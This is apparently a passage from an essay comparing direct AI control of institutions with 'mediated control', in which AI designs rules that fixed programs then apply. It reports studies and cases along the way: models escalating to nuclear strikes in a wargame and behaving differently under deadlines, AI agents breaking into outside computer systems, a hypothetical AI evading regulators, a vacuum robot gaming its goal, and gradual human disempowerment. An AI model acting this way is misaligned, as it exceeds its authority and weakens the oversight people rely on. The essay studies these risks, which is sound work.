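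The political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and sided mostly with Perrow. In one incident during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. Nobody had planned for that interaction, but an officer had just enough time to drive onto the runway and stop them.

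The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how many others followed the same practices and failed. The findings are still useful for judging an AI controller. Carrier crews often improvise, but in front of colleagues who know what normal work looks like and can stop them. An AI that acted unexpectedly would weaken this protection unless it announced its actions early enough for someone to object.

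### RAND's simulated power grid

The American research organisation RAND has simulated what happens as more of a power grid's operators use AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing mathematical game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and they bear the production costs. Load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to take and earn revenue from it. All players lose if production does not match consumption.

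At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its decision, unless a simulated network fault has cut that operator off. The program then draws the operator's action at random, turning the actions' payoffs into probabilities with the kind of formula that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Operators usually take the action that has the highest payoff and occasionally take a bad one.

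In the main experiment, AI affects only which actions an operator can choose from. An operator with AI can pick any action, while one without it can pick only actions close to its current one, because the experiment assumes that people cannot judge distant options well and prefer to avoid large swings. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind, and in two further versions to six operators of only one kind. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps and tracked social welfare, which is the operators' combined benefits minus their costs and the penalty for any mismatch.

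With one AI operator of each kind, welfare rose slowly to its best level and stayed there. With a few more (three of each kind in one passage of the paper, six in another), it rose faster and remained fairly steady. As the number grew further, welfare rose faster still, but more and more runs then slid towards a much worse state, with a loss roughly 300 times as large as at the best level. The grid stayed at its best level only while AI operators were in the minority.

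According to the working paper, an AI operator that happens to choose badly can choose something very far from the grid's current state. The next operator may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong kind, its own limits are too narrow, or it also makes a mistake. A bad choice by an operator without AI is always a small step, which the next operator can usually correct. The operators without AI therefore acted as a buffer, and the grid became unstable when too few of them remained. RAND's popular account said that these operators "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves, but the simulated operators do not try to interpret one another's moves.

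Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages AI might bring: deciding more often, losing the network connection half as often, and choosing the best action more consistently. None of them caused a slide. Restricting AI operators to nearby actions prevented the slide, the worst outcome in this model, but also gave up most of the gain. Welfare settled at a loss about 65 times as large as in the best runs.

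The experiment's result depends less on AI than it seems to. When the researchers first rebuilt the original game, every operator had the full list of actions, and many runs deteriorated in the same way with no AI in the model. The cause is a wide range of action combined with occasional mistakes, whoever makes them. The harmful moves were random errors, not inventions, so the simulation does not show that good new ideas destabilise a grid. It also leaves out the kind of cascade that happened in 1965, because it has no lines that can overload. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier results they built on, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper is weak evidence about real grids, but it identifies a way that several individually successful AI operators could do badly together.

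#### One operator's invention is another's disturbance

Control engineers use the word *disturbance* for a change that a controller did not choose and has to correct. On a shared power grid, every operator's decision is a disturbance to the others, even when it is a good decision. Suppose that a line between two regions has 100 megawatts to spare. The AI that runs the northern region finds an unusual schedule that saves money by sending another 80 megawatts over the line. On the same day, the AI in the south finds one that needs 60 megawatts of the same spare capacity. Each schedule passes every check on its own, but together they overload the line by 40 megawatts. Two conventional dispatchers would be less likely to overload it, since each would know roughly what the other does on such a day.

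If the northern operator publishes its schedule the day before, the southern operator can plan around it, however inventive the schedule is. A new schedule endangers neighbours mainly when they first learn of it through its effects. This is another reason to treat designing and operating differently, since neighbours can see a design before it goes into service.

### When every institution uses the same model

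Operators could also become easier for one another to predict by all using the same AI, but then they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Agents that vote on a decision inside one office already share some of their errors, and the problem grows when many institutions rely on one model. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one sound applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same data, all five will refuse one in ten.

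Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a subtler cost, which arises even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) they study two firms that hire from the same candidates. The same thing can happen to two research councils. Let each council fund one of three proposals, two of them sound and one flawed, with chance deciding which council picks first. Each can rank the proposals with its own staff or buy an algorithm that both have access to. The staff put the flawed proposal first 30% of the time, second 20% and last 50%. The algorithm puts it first only 10% of the time, second 50% and last 40%. A council's chance of funding the flawed proposal is then:

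| This council uses | Other council uses its staff | Other council uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 29% | 33% |
| The algorithm | 17% | 30% |

This council does better with the algorithm whatever the other council does. If both follow that reasoning, each has a 30% chance of funding the flawed proposal, which is slightly worse than if neither had bought the algorithm. The harm falls on the council that picks second, because it gets the runner-up from a ranking the first council has already used, whereas a separate review by different people might have caught the flaw.

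These numbers are made up to show the effect, and the loss is only one percentage point. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss is possible for a broad class of ranking errors, but not that it is common. An algorithm that was nearly always right would still be better for both councils.

#### Whether different models think alike

Even if a government told its offices to buy from different suppliers, their AI models might still resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They took this and similar results as a sign that models give similar answers even to questions with no right answer.

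In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, fewer than sculptors or pickpockets, and fires, glaciers, candles and other images had smaller shares. In 2,150 answers shared by Jiang's team, rivers accounted for 90% and weaving for only 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

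Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original study measured convergence. Jiang and colleagues counted answers as converging if their similarity score passed 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the *same* question, 20% to 32% also passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who may well give similar answers too.

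This dispute is about metaphors, so it doesn't settle how similar different models' decisions would be in a benefits office. But even by the critics' figures, models from several companies can favour the same answer most of the time. An AI's idea may therefore surprise the officials who receive it even if every other office's AI has produced the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so an institution that wants independent opinions can seek them by changing its prompts, without waiting for new models.

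### Simulated commons and crises

Controllers that share a resource are also affected by each other's choices over time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can manage this, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what the others took, and then talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish are left, the lake is dead. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

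If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double back to 100 every time. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for everyone's catch in the third. An extra two tons each, which would hardly show in any one agent's record, wipes out the fish within three months.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so random draws do not explain the collapses. They attributed most collapses to the agents' failure to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. Agents did considerably better when told to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents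 after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded it to take less.

The models tested in GovSim are long out of date, and newer ones may do the arithmetic easily. Researchers have since changed the social conditions. GovSim gave all its agents equal rights, which is rare in real institutions, so *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces an agent that may seize everything left in the pool. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relations between the agents and who is connected to whom. Ordinary software could still easily manage a lake with a known growth rate, since a program that capped the total catch at half the stock would sustain the fish indefinitely.

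#### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put more recent models into a simulated conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally a simulated accident made a chosen action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

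At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that left no margin for error, and an accident turned it into all-out war, much as a small rise in power set off the 1965 blackout.

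GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, mistook GPT-5.2's caution for weakness, and lost when GPT-5.2 suddenly escalated. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would also have wrongly expected restraint.

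These results cannot show how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Each turn, the rules award territory to whichever side escalates further, and enough territory wins the game, so a model playing to win has good reason to escalate. The instructions also describe one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No people played under the same rules, although Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample and that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Other institutions can draw only the narrower lesson that a model's caution under one set of conditions may disappear under another.

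### Losing influence gradually

A cascade is sudden and obvious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route to catastrophe in which nothing needs to break down.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, institutions come to need people less.
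3. Competition makes it costly to hold back, because a company or country that keeps people in the work falls behind one that does not.
4. Workers, voters and customers then lose the leverage that kept institutions attentive to them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and weaker laws speed up the replacement of workers.
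6. Eventually people may have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if nearly all of them want to.

A benefits office could start to depend on an AI without making any bad decisions. It buys an AI that handles claims well and stops replacing the clerks who retire. After fifteen years, nobody in the office can decide a claim or tell whether the AI is deciding them properly, so the office cannot switch it off even if the law allows it to.

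*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many minor disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The office without clerks fits that description, since a fault that the old staff would have worked around for a week could now stop all payments.

Fixed programs could also make clerks unnecessary, so denying inventive AI direct control would not by itself prevent this outcome.

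*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance, but this would still require a continuing series of small ones. If progress stopped while agents still failed at a substantial share of ordinary tasks, institutions would still need people and the process would halt partway. However, recent progress shows little sign of stopping.

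Step 4 is also open to doubt. Governments still serve pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and have legal rights. People whose work AI had taken over might keep their influence in the same way. But votes and rights have force only as long as officials, judges, police and soldiers act on them, and AI might take over those jobs too. If so, which jobs a government gives to AI matters more than how many.

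## Arguments for letting a creative system take decisions

Supporters of letting a creative AI take decisions can admit that it is hard to predict but deny that this matters. Its results may be easier to predict than its actions, and a changing world may require responses that a rulebook doesn't contain. Human officials are erratic too, and some terrible failures of government came from programs that worked exactly as designed.

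### Unforeseen moves, foreseeable results

A person playing chess against a strong engine does not know its next move but knows who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped found, explains the idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. So programmers who want an engine that plays better than they do must give up predicting its moves. They still know that its goal is to win, and they may know that it is good at winning.

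A system can be hard to predict in this way without being erratic. Suppose a spectator estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects very different results from their games. A move the spectator thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move that the spectator failed to appreciate if Deep Blue does. Rivelli's whimsical controller resembles RandomBlue, and a defender of creative AI can say that a capable system would resemble Deep Blue.

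Chess ratings allow this kind of forecast in numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, and a draw counts as half a point, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. Anyone who knows the ratings can make this forecast without looking at the board.

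The ratings, however, rest on a great many games whose results both players accept. Deep Blue had no such record when it met the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It lost their first match 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in 1997. In the first game of the second match, it played a rook move that made little sense. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov took the move as a sign of very deep calculation, but one of the machine's designers said that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had played one at random.

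Few social systems have both a clear measure of success and a long record. Grid dispatch comes closest, because dispatchers make decisions every few minutes and anyone can add up the cost of fuel and count how often voltages left their limits. But the record contains much more data on ordinary days than on emergencies. A benefits office can score an AI on old files where the regulations determine the answer, but not on hardship cases. The closest measure for courts is how often higher courts overturn their decisions, which only measures agreement with other judges.

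Central banks make too few decisions for anyone to judge them quickly by their record. If a good committee makes the right choice 60% of the time and a poor one 50%, an observer would need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual level of statistical confidence. A chess engine can play 150 games in an evening, but a committee that meets eight times a year would take almost 19 years to make that many decisions. Economists would also have to agree on which choices had been right.

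Being confident in a capable system also only means expecting it to reach the goal it actually has. A more capable version of the robot vacuum cleaner that punctured its own bag would only have found that trick sooner. And a chess engine's surprises are confined to the game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything an engine might do in the game but can easily foresee its behaviour in the wider world. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 were not confined in this way.

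An AI's unusual decisions are no reason to reject it if it has a long record and an agreed measure of performance. Engineers could reasonably let such an AI choose generator settings within enforced limits without understanding every choice. But a good average result is not enough for a benefits claimant who needs to plan.

### A response for every disturbance

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set out his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in. Under this law, a regulator can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets.

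Suppose a control room faces 12 kinds of fault and has three switching plans, and that each plan leads to a different result for each fault. A plan can then restore normal voltage after at most one kind of fault, so the three plans can restore it after at most three. The same limit applies to any other result. Since no result can cover more than three of the 12 faults, there must be at least

$$\frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}=\frac{12}{3}=4$$

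different outcomes, however cleverly the operators choose. To reach normal voltage every time, they would need 12 plans.

A defender of creative AI can argue that government officials who can only choose responses from a rulebook will fail to control some outcomes. The rulebook holds a limited number of responses, while new kinds of fraud, illness, weather and trade keep appearing, so the number of uncontrolled outcomes will grow. An AI that can devise a new response to each new disturbance would not have this limit.

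The calculation holds only if each plan gives a different result for each fault, which is often not the case. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, but it can control a house's temperature in many kinds of weather because walls and insulation make most of them feel the same inside. If each switching plan could give the same result for two kinds of fault, the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. Engineers can therefore also gain control by making the system less sensitive to faults, for example by adding spare capacity to power lines.

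#### Cybersyn

The British management consultant Stafford Beer tried to apply Ashby's law to a national economy. In 1971 he began advising the Chilean government of Salvador Allende, which was taking over much of the country's industry. A minister in Santiago could not have as many responses as the factories had problems. Beer's answer was a project called Cybersyn, which Eden Medina describes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

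1. Factories sent figures on things like output, raw materials and absent workers to the capital by telex.
2. A computer program compared the figures with their normal range and looked for early signs of a change.
3. If something looked wrong, the factory's own managers heard about it first and had a set time to deal with it.
4. If they did not solve the problem in time, the alert went up to the next level, and eventually to the government.

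Cybersyn also had a futuristic operations room with seven chairs and screens on the walls, but the room remained a prototype. The project's main practical test came in October 1972, when a strike by some 40,000 truck drivers threatened supplies. Officials used the telex machines to find out what was needed where and which roads were open. One of them, Gustavo Silva, later said that this let them supply the capital with about 200 trucks. The telex network had proved useful, but a military coup ended the project in September 1973, before anyone could find out whether the rest of the design could help run an economy.

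Cybersyn offers little support for an inventive central controller. Beer relied on factory workers to supply the missing variety of responses and used the software to detect problems. Ashby's law likewise requires a regulator to have many responses, but not to invent them while it is running. A fixed program that controls ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings, which engineers can test in advance. A creative AI can help add responses between emergencies, as the language model did when it wrote new scheduling programs.

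A wider choice of responses is not always an improvement, since in RAND's simulation it also allowed larger mistakes. Ashby's law gives the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the regulator will choose the right one.

The argument still applies to faults that nobody has listed. If a program has plans for 12 kinds of fault and meets a thirteenth, it will apply a plan that does not fit, or do nothing. A controller with a fixed list therefore needs some way to recognise that a case is new and to get help. A creative AI could help by proposing a response. Whether it should also carry out the response depends mostly on how long people have to check it and how much damage a wrong one would do.

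### Inconsistent people

The complaint that an AI might treat two identical claimants differently also applies to people. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein collected evidence of how much people's judgements of the same thing vary. They call this unwanted variation noise, and Hägele and colleagues measured it in language models as variance.

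- In 1981, researchers gave 208 American federal judges the same 16 invented cases. In only three did all the judges agree that the offender should go to prison. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15.
- Underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected any two of them to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as when one asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700.
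- Among American immigration judges who received asylum cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.
- Software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days. Their own two estimates differed by 71% on average.

These findings supply part of the human side of the comparison that Rivelli does not make.

#### Models and judges on the same cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, made such a comparison. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The reverse was true of the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*,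 had found the same pattern as GPT-4o's in 91 elite law students. Posner and Saran also tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges.

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on a dispute over a car accident. The decision-maker had to work out whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. In half of the versions the court was in Wyoming, which settles this by a fixed rule, and in the other half it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given the same case to 61 federal judges, with 50 minutes to decide it, and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges.

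The difference is striking, but the case involved a technical question with a correct answer, the kind judges often leave to their clerks. The original experiment was also public before these models appeared, so it may have been in their training data. The evidence that sympathy sways judges is mixed, because Klerman and Spamann found no effect when they varied which side was sympathetic.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

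Comparing sentences with the judges' average strongly favours anything consistent. Suppose three judges impose 2, 4 and 9 years, for an average of 5. Their sentences differ from that average by a mean of 2.7 years, while a machine that gives everybody 6 years is off by only 1. If judges as a group are too harsh, the machine will be too harsh as well.

#### Consistency and good judgement

Posner is not convinced the models should replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. A judge who departs from the rule may be biased, or may have noticed something the rule's writers overlooked. *Silicon Formalism* counts both as errors, but acknowledges that some departures under a loose standard may be legitimate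 discretion. The war-crimes case is poor support for the judges, though, because a defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether the lower court followed precedent.

The models also seem less consistent where the law is unclear. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They asked three models each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound reasoning in them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

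Twenty attempts are a strict test, because a model that gave the same answer 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of contradicting itself at least once. No judge has to decide the same appeal 20 times, and the human judges had disagreed on every one of these questions. The models were also old by 2026, but newer ones may share a related weakness. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text can lead a model to a wildly different conclusion. This matters because the lawyers who write the questions have a stake in the answer.

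Any decision on a question that could go either way has an element of chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe how Judge James Shull of Virginia settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office. Posner said that in such close cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can question a judge's motives, appeal the decision, and in an extreme case have the judge removed. An office can stop using a model, but this punishes nobody and gives the losing party no one to hold to account. Posner also doubts whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision.

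Human inconsistency is also difficult to use as an argument for *creative* AI, because the models did well in these experiments by applying the rule and ignoring everything else, not by being creative. If courts need more consistency, they can also get it from tighter rules. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) found that after Congress introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9.

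Because people are inconsistent, an AI shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. If a model makes fewer errors than clerks do when applying a table of deductions, its occasional errors are a weak reason not to use it. A court could also have a model read every draft judgment and point out where the judge has departed from precedent. Judges would then have to explain departures that might reflect bias, but could still depart from precedent for good reasons.

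### Harm from predictable systems

A system can follow its rules perfectly and still do great harm. Australia pays unemployment benefits every fortnight and reduces them based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From 2015, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, the government compared the earnings recipients reported with the annual incomes in their tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply better evidence, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as that person's earnings in every fortnight.

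A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her $26,000 in earnings averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If each dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents, averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid her by $500 in each of her 13 fortnights without work. She receives a demand for $6,500, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and those with irregular earnings are especially likely to need benefits.

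At the scheme's peak in 2017, the government sent 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party. *Accountability and justice*, a report from before the official inquiry, estimates that the government claimed $1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. Some other counts of the people affected exceed 500,000. The government had hoped to save $1.5 billion, but the Greens, citing the inquiry, say the scheme had a net cost of $565 million after refunds and other expenses.

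The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) relays from the report that no person meaningfully checked the debts before notices went out during the scheme's online phase. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019. The next year it settled a class action and cancelled all debts that depended on averaging.

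The program was deterministic, and anyone who knew the formula could predict its output, so none of this came from randomness or invention. It would have passed a test against its specification, because the mistake was in the specification. A program that made random errors at the same rate might have been easier to stop, since some of its mistakes would have affected people with more time and money to fight them.

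#### Too much obedience

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that an AI that obeys too well may be more dangerous than one that rebels. Its title refers to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to complete its mission. Its real-world examples include trading programs that set off a sudden market crash while pursuing profit, and YouTube's recommendations, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching. On this view, an institution needs decision-makers who can recognise when an instruction no longer makes sense.

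The most famous example of such a decision-maker is Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov told them it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

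Invented figures show why Petrov's suspicion made sense. If a real attack came on one night in 100,000 and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, officers would see one true alarm and about 100 false ones over 100,000 nights. An officer who treated every alarm as an attack would almost always be wrong. A purely obedient machine in Petrov's place would have passed the warning on. His superiors might still have doubted it, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

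#### Objecting and inventing

Petrov, however, declined to confirm a warning he had reason to doubt, and did not devise a new strategy. He doubted the warning because he knew something about real attacks that the satellites did not measure. Commanders could have turned his reasoning into a fixed rule that no warning counts until a second kind of sensor confirms it.

People saw the problem with Robodebt too. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging was unlawful without a change in legislation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and on the dishonesty that kept the legal problem hidden. Her recommendations fit this diagnosis. She wanted frontline staff to have a real say when the agency designs new programs, people to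 have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, independent experts to be able to inspect the rules and algorithms, and a public body to have the power to audit them. The Brookings commentary also ends by recommending testing, incident reports and licences, and does not propose machines that overrule their instructions.

Several of the dangers that Brookings describes would be worse with a creative system. A company's AI that escapes its regulators because it was told to maximise profit is following its instructions inventively, and a less inventive program with the same goal would never find that route. Robodebt's formula repeated one mistake, so once people understood it they could identify exactly whose debts were wrong.

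An AI could itself object to a decision. A language model that read the woman's payslips would probably notice that she had earned nothing while she was on benefits, and it could hold back the notice until a clerk had checked it. The AI would need only the power to stop a decision and pass it to someone, which is much less than the power to replace it with its own. Even the power to stop decisions needs limits. Holding back a demand for money does little harm, but holding back a benefit payment can leave a household unable to pay its rent, and if Petrov had been wrong, he would have silenced a true warning.

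The argument from obedience is strongest against full automation, whether by a fixed formula or a language model. A ministry that replaced its clerks with software that never refused an instruction could carry out an unlawful policy faster and more completely than Robodebt's managers did.

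## Letting AI design the rules and fixed programs apply them

Mediated control lets a government use an AI's inventiveness to design rules, while people approve the rules and fixed programs apply them. But people also designed and approved Robodebt, so how well this arrangement works depends on the quality of the checks.

### Mediated control step by step

Rivelli divides the work in mediated control as follows:

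1. An AI designs a program for a given problem, or a written procedure if people have to do the work. It may also devise general methods for producing such programs, so he calls it a "meta-programmer".
2. Engineers test each part of the program alone, then the parts together, then the whole system, using rare inputs, hostile inputs and simulated faults. Where they can, they prove the most critical parts correct. They send faulty designs back for another attempt.
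3. People decide whether to adopt a design, which of several to adopt, and how to use it. In a democracy, elected bodies or a referendum would ideally make this decision.
4. Ordinary computers run the program. Where a computer can't do the job, officials follow the procedure to the letter, acting as "human computers".

Suppose a ministry needs a better way to deduct irregular earnings from benefits. An AI proposes five formulas, engineers test them on old case files, and parliament picks one. Once the formula is law, a claimant can look it up and work out how much a part-time job would reduce her benefits.

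Rivelli sets three conditions for the programs. The AI must build them from separate modules, so that engineers can test or replace one without affecting the rest. It must document what each module does, why it chose that design and how the module serves the whole system. Reviewers who still don't understand a module can question the AI in a chat. Engineers must monitor the program in simulation and in service, because some faults appear only when it runs.

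He summarises his proposal as "we need AGIs to produce solutions, not actions". He presents it as a thought experiment or, at most, a very general guideline, but Google manages its data centres in a very similar way.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

A program called Borg assigns each incoming job in Google's data centres to a machine with enough free processors and memory. A poor assignment can use up a machine's memory while most of its processors are idle, leaving those processors stranded because no other job fits. To avoid this, Google had AlphaEvolve search for a good rule for Borg to use when ranking the machines that could take a job.

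In its 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind describes the method:

1. Engineers supply a starting program, mark the part that may change and write an evaluator to score the results. For Borg, the search started from the ranking rule already in use.
2. Language models read earlier candidates with their scores and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new candidate. For Borg it used a simulator of Google's data centres, fed with records of past jobs and capacity.
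4. A database keeps promising candidates for later prompts, including some that differ from the current best, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.
5. For Borg, engineers then tested the winning rule on recent records that the search had not used, and finally put it into service everywhere.

The rule that came out is a function of seven lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

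$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, three machines might compare like this:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

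The job would leave machine B with 18 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of free memory, so few other jobs could use those processors. The two fractions in the formula grow when a job takes very unequal shares of a machine's processors and memory, so B gets a poor score. Machine C gets the best score because the job would take small, equal shares of both.

An engineer can check this arithmetic by hand. Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error to rank the machines itself. Google chose the formula because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. Since Google did not have to give up performance to get a readable rule, we can't learn from this case what an institution should do when the readable rule performs worse.

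In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that the rule had been in service for over a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Outsiders can't check the company's figure because they have no access to the data centres.

Much of the safety came from limiting what the AI could change. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even an absurd formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. A city could similarly let an AI design the order in which inspectors visit restaurants, while the law still set the hygiene standards and fines.

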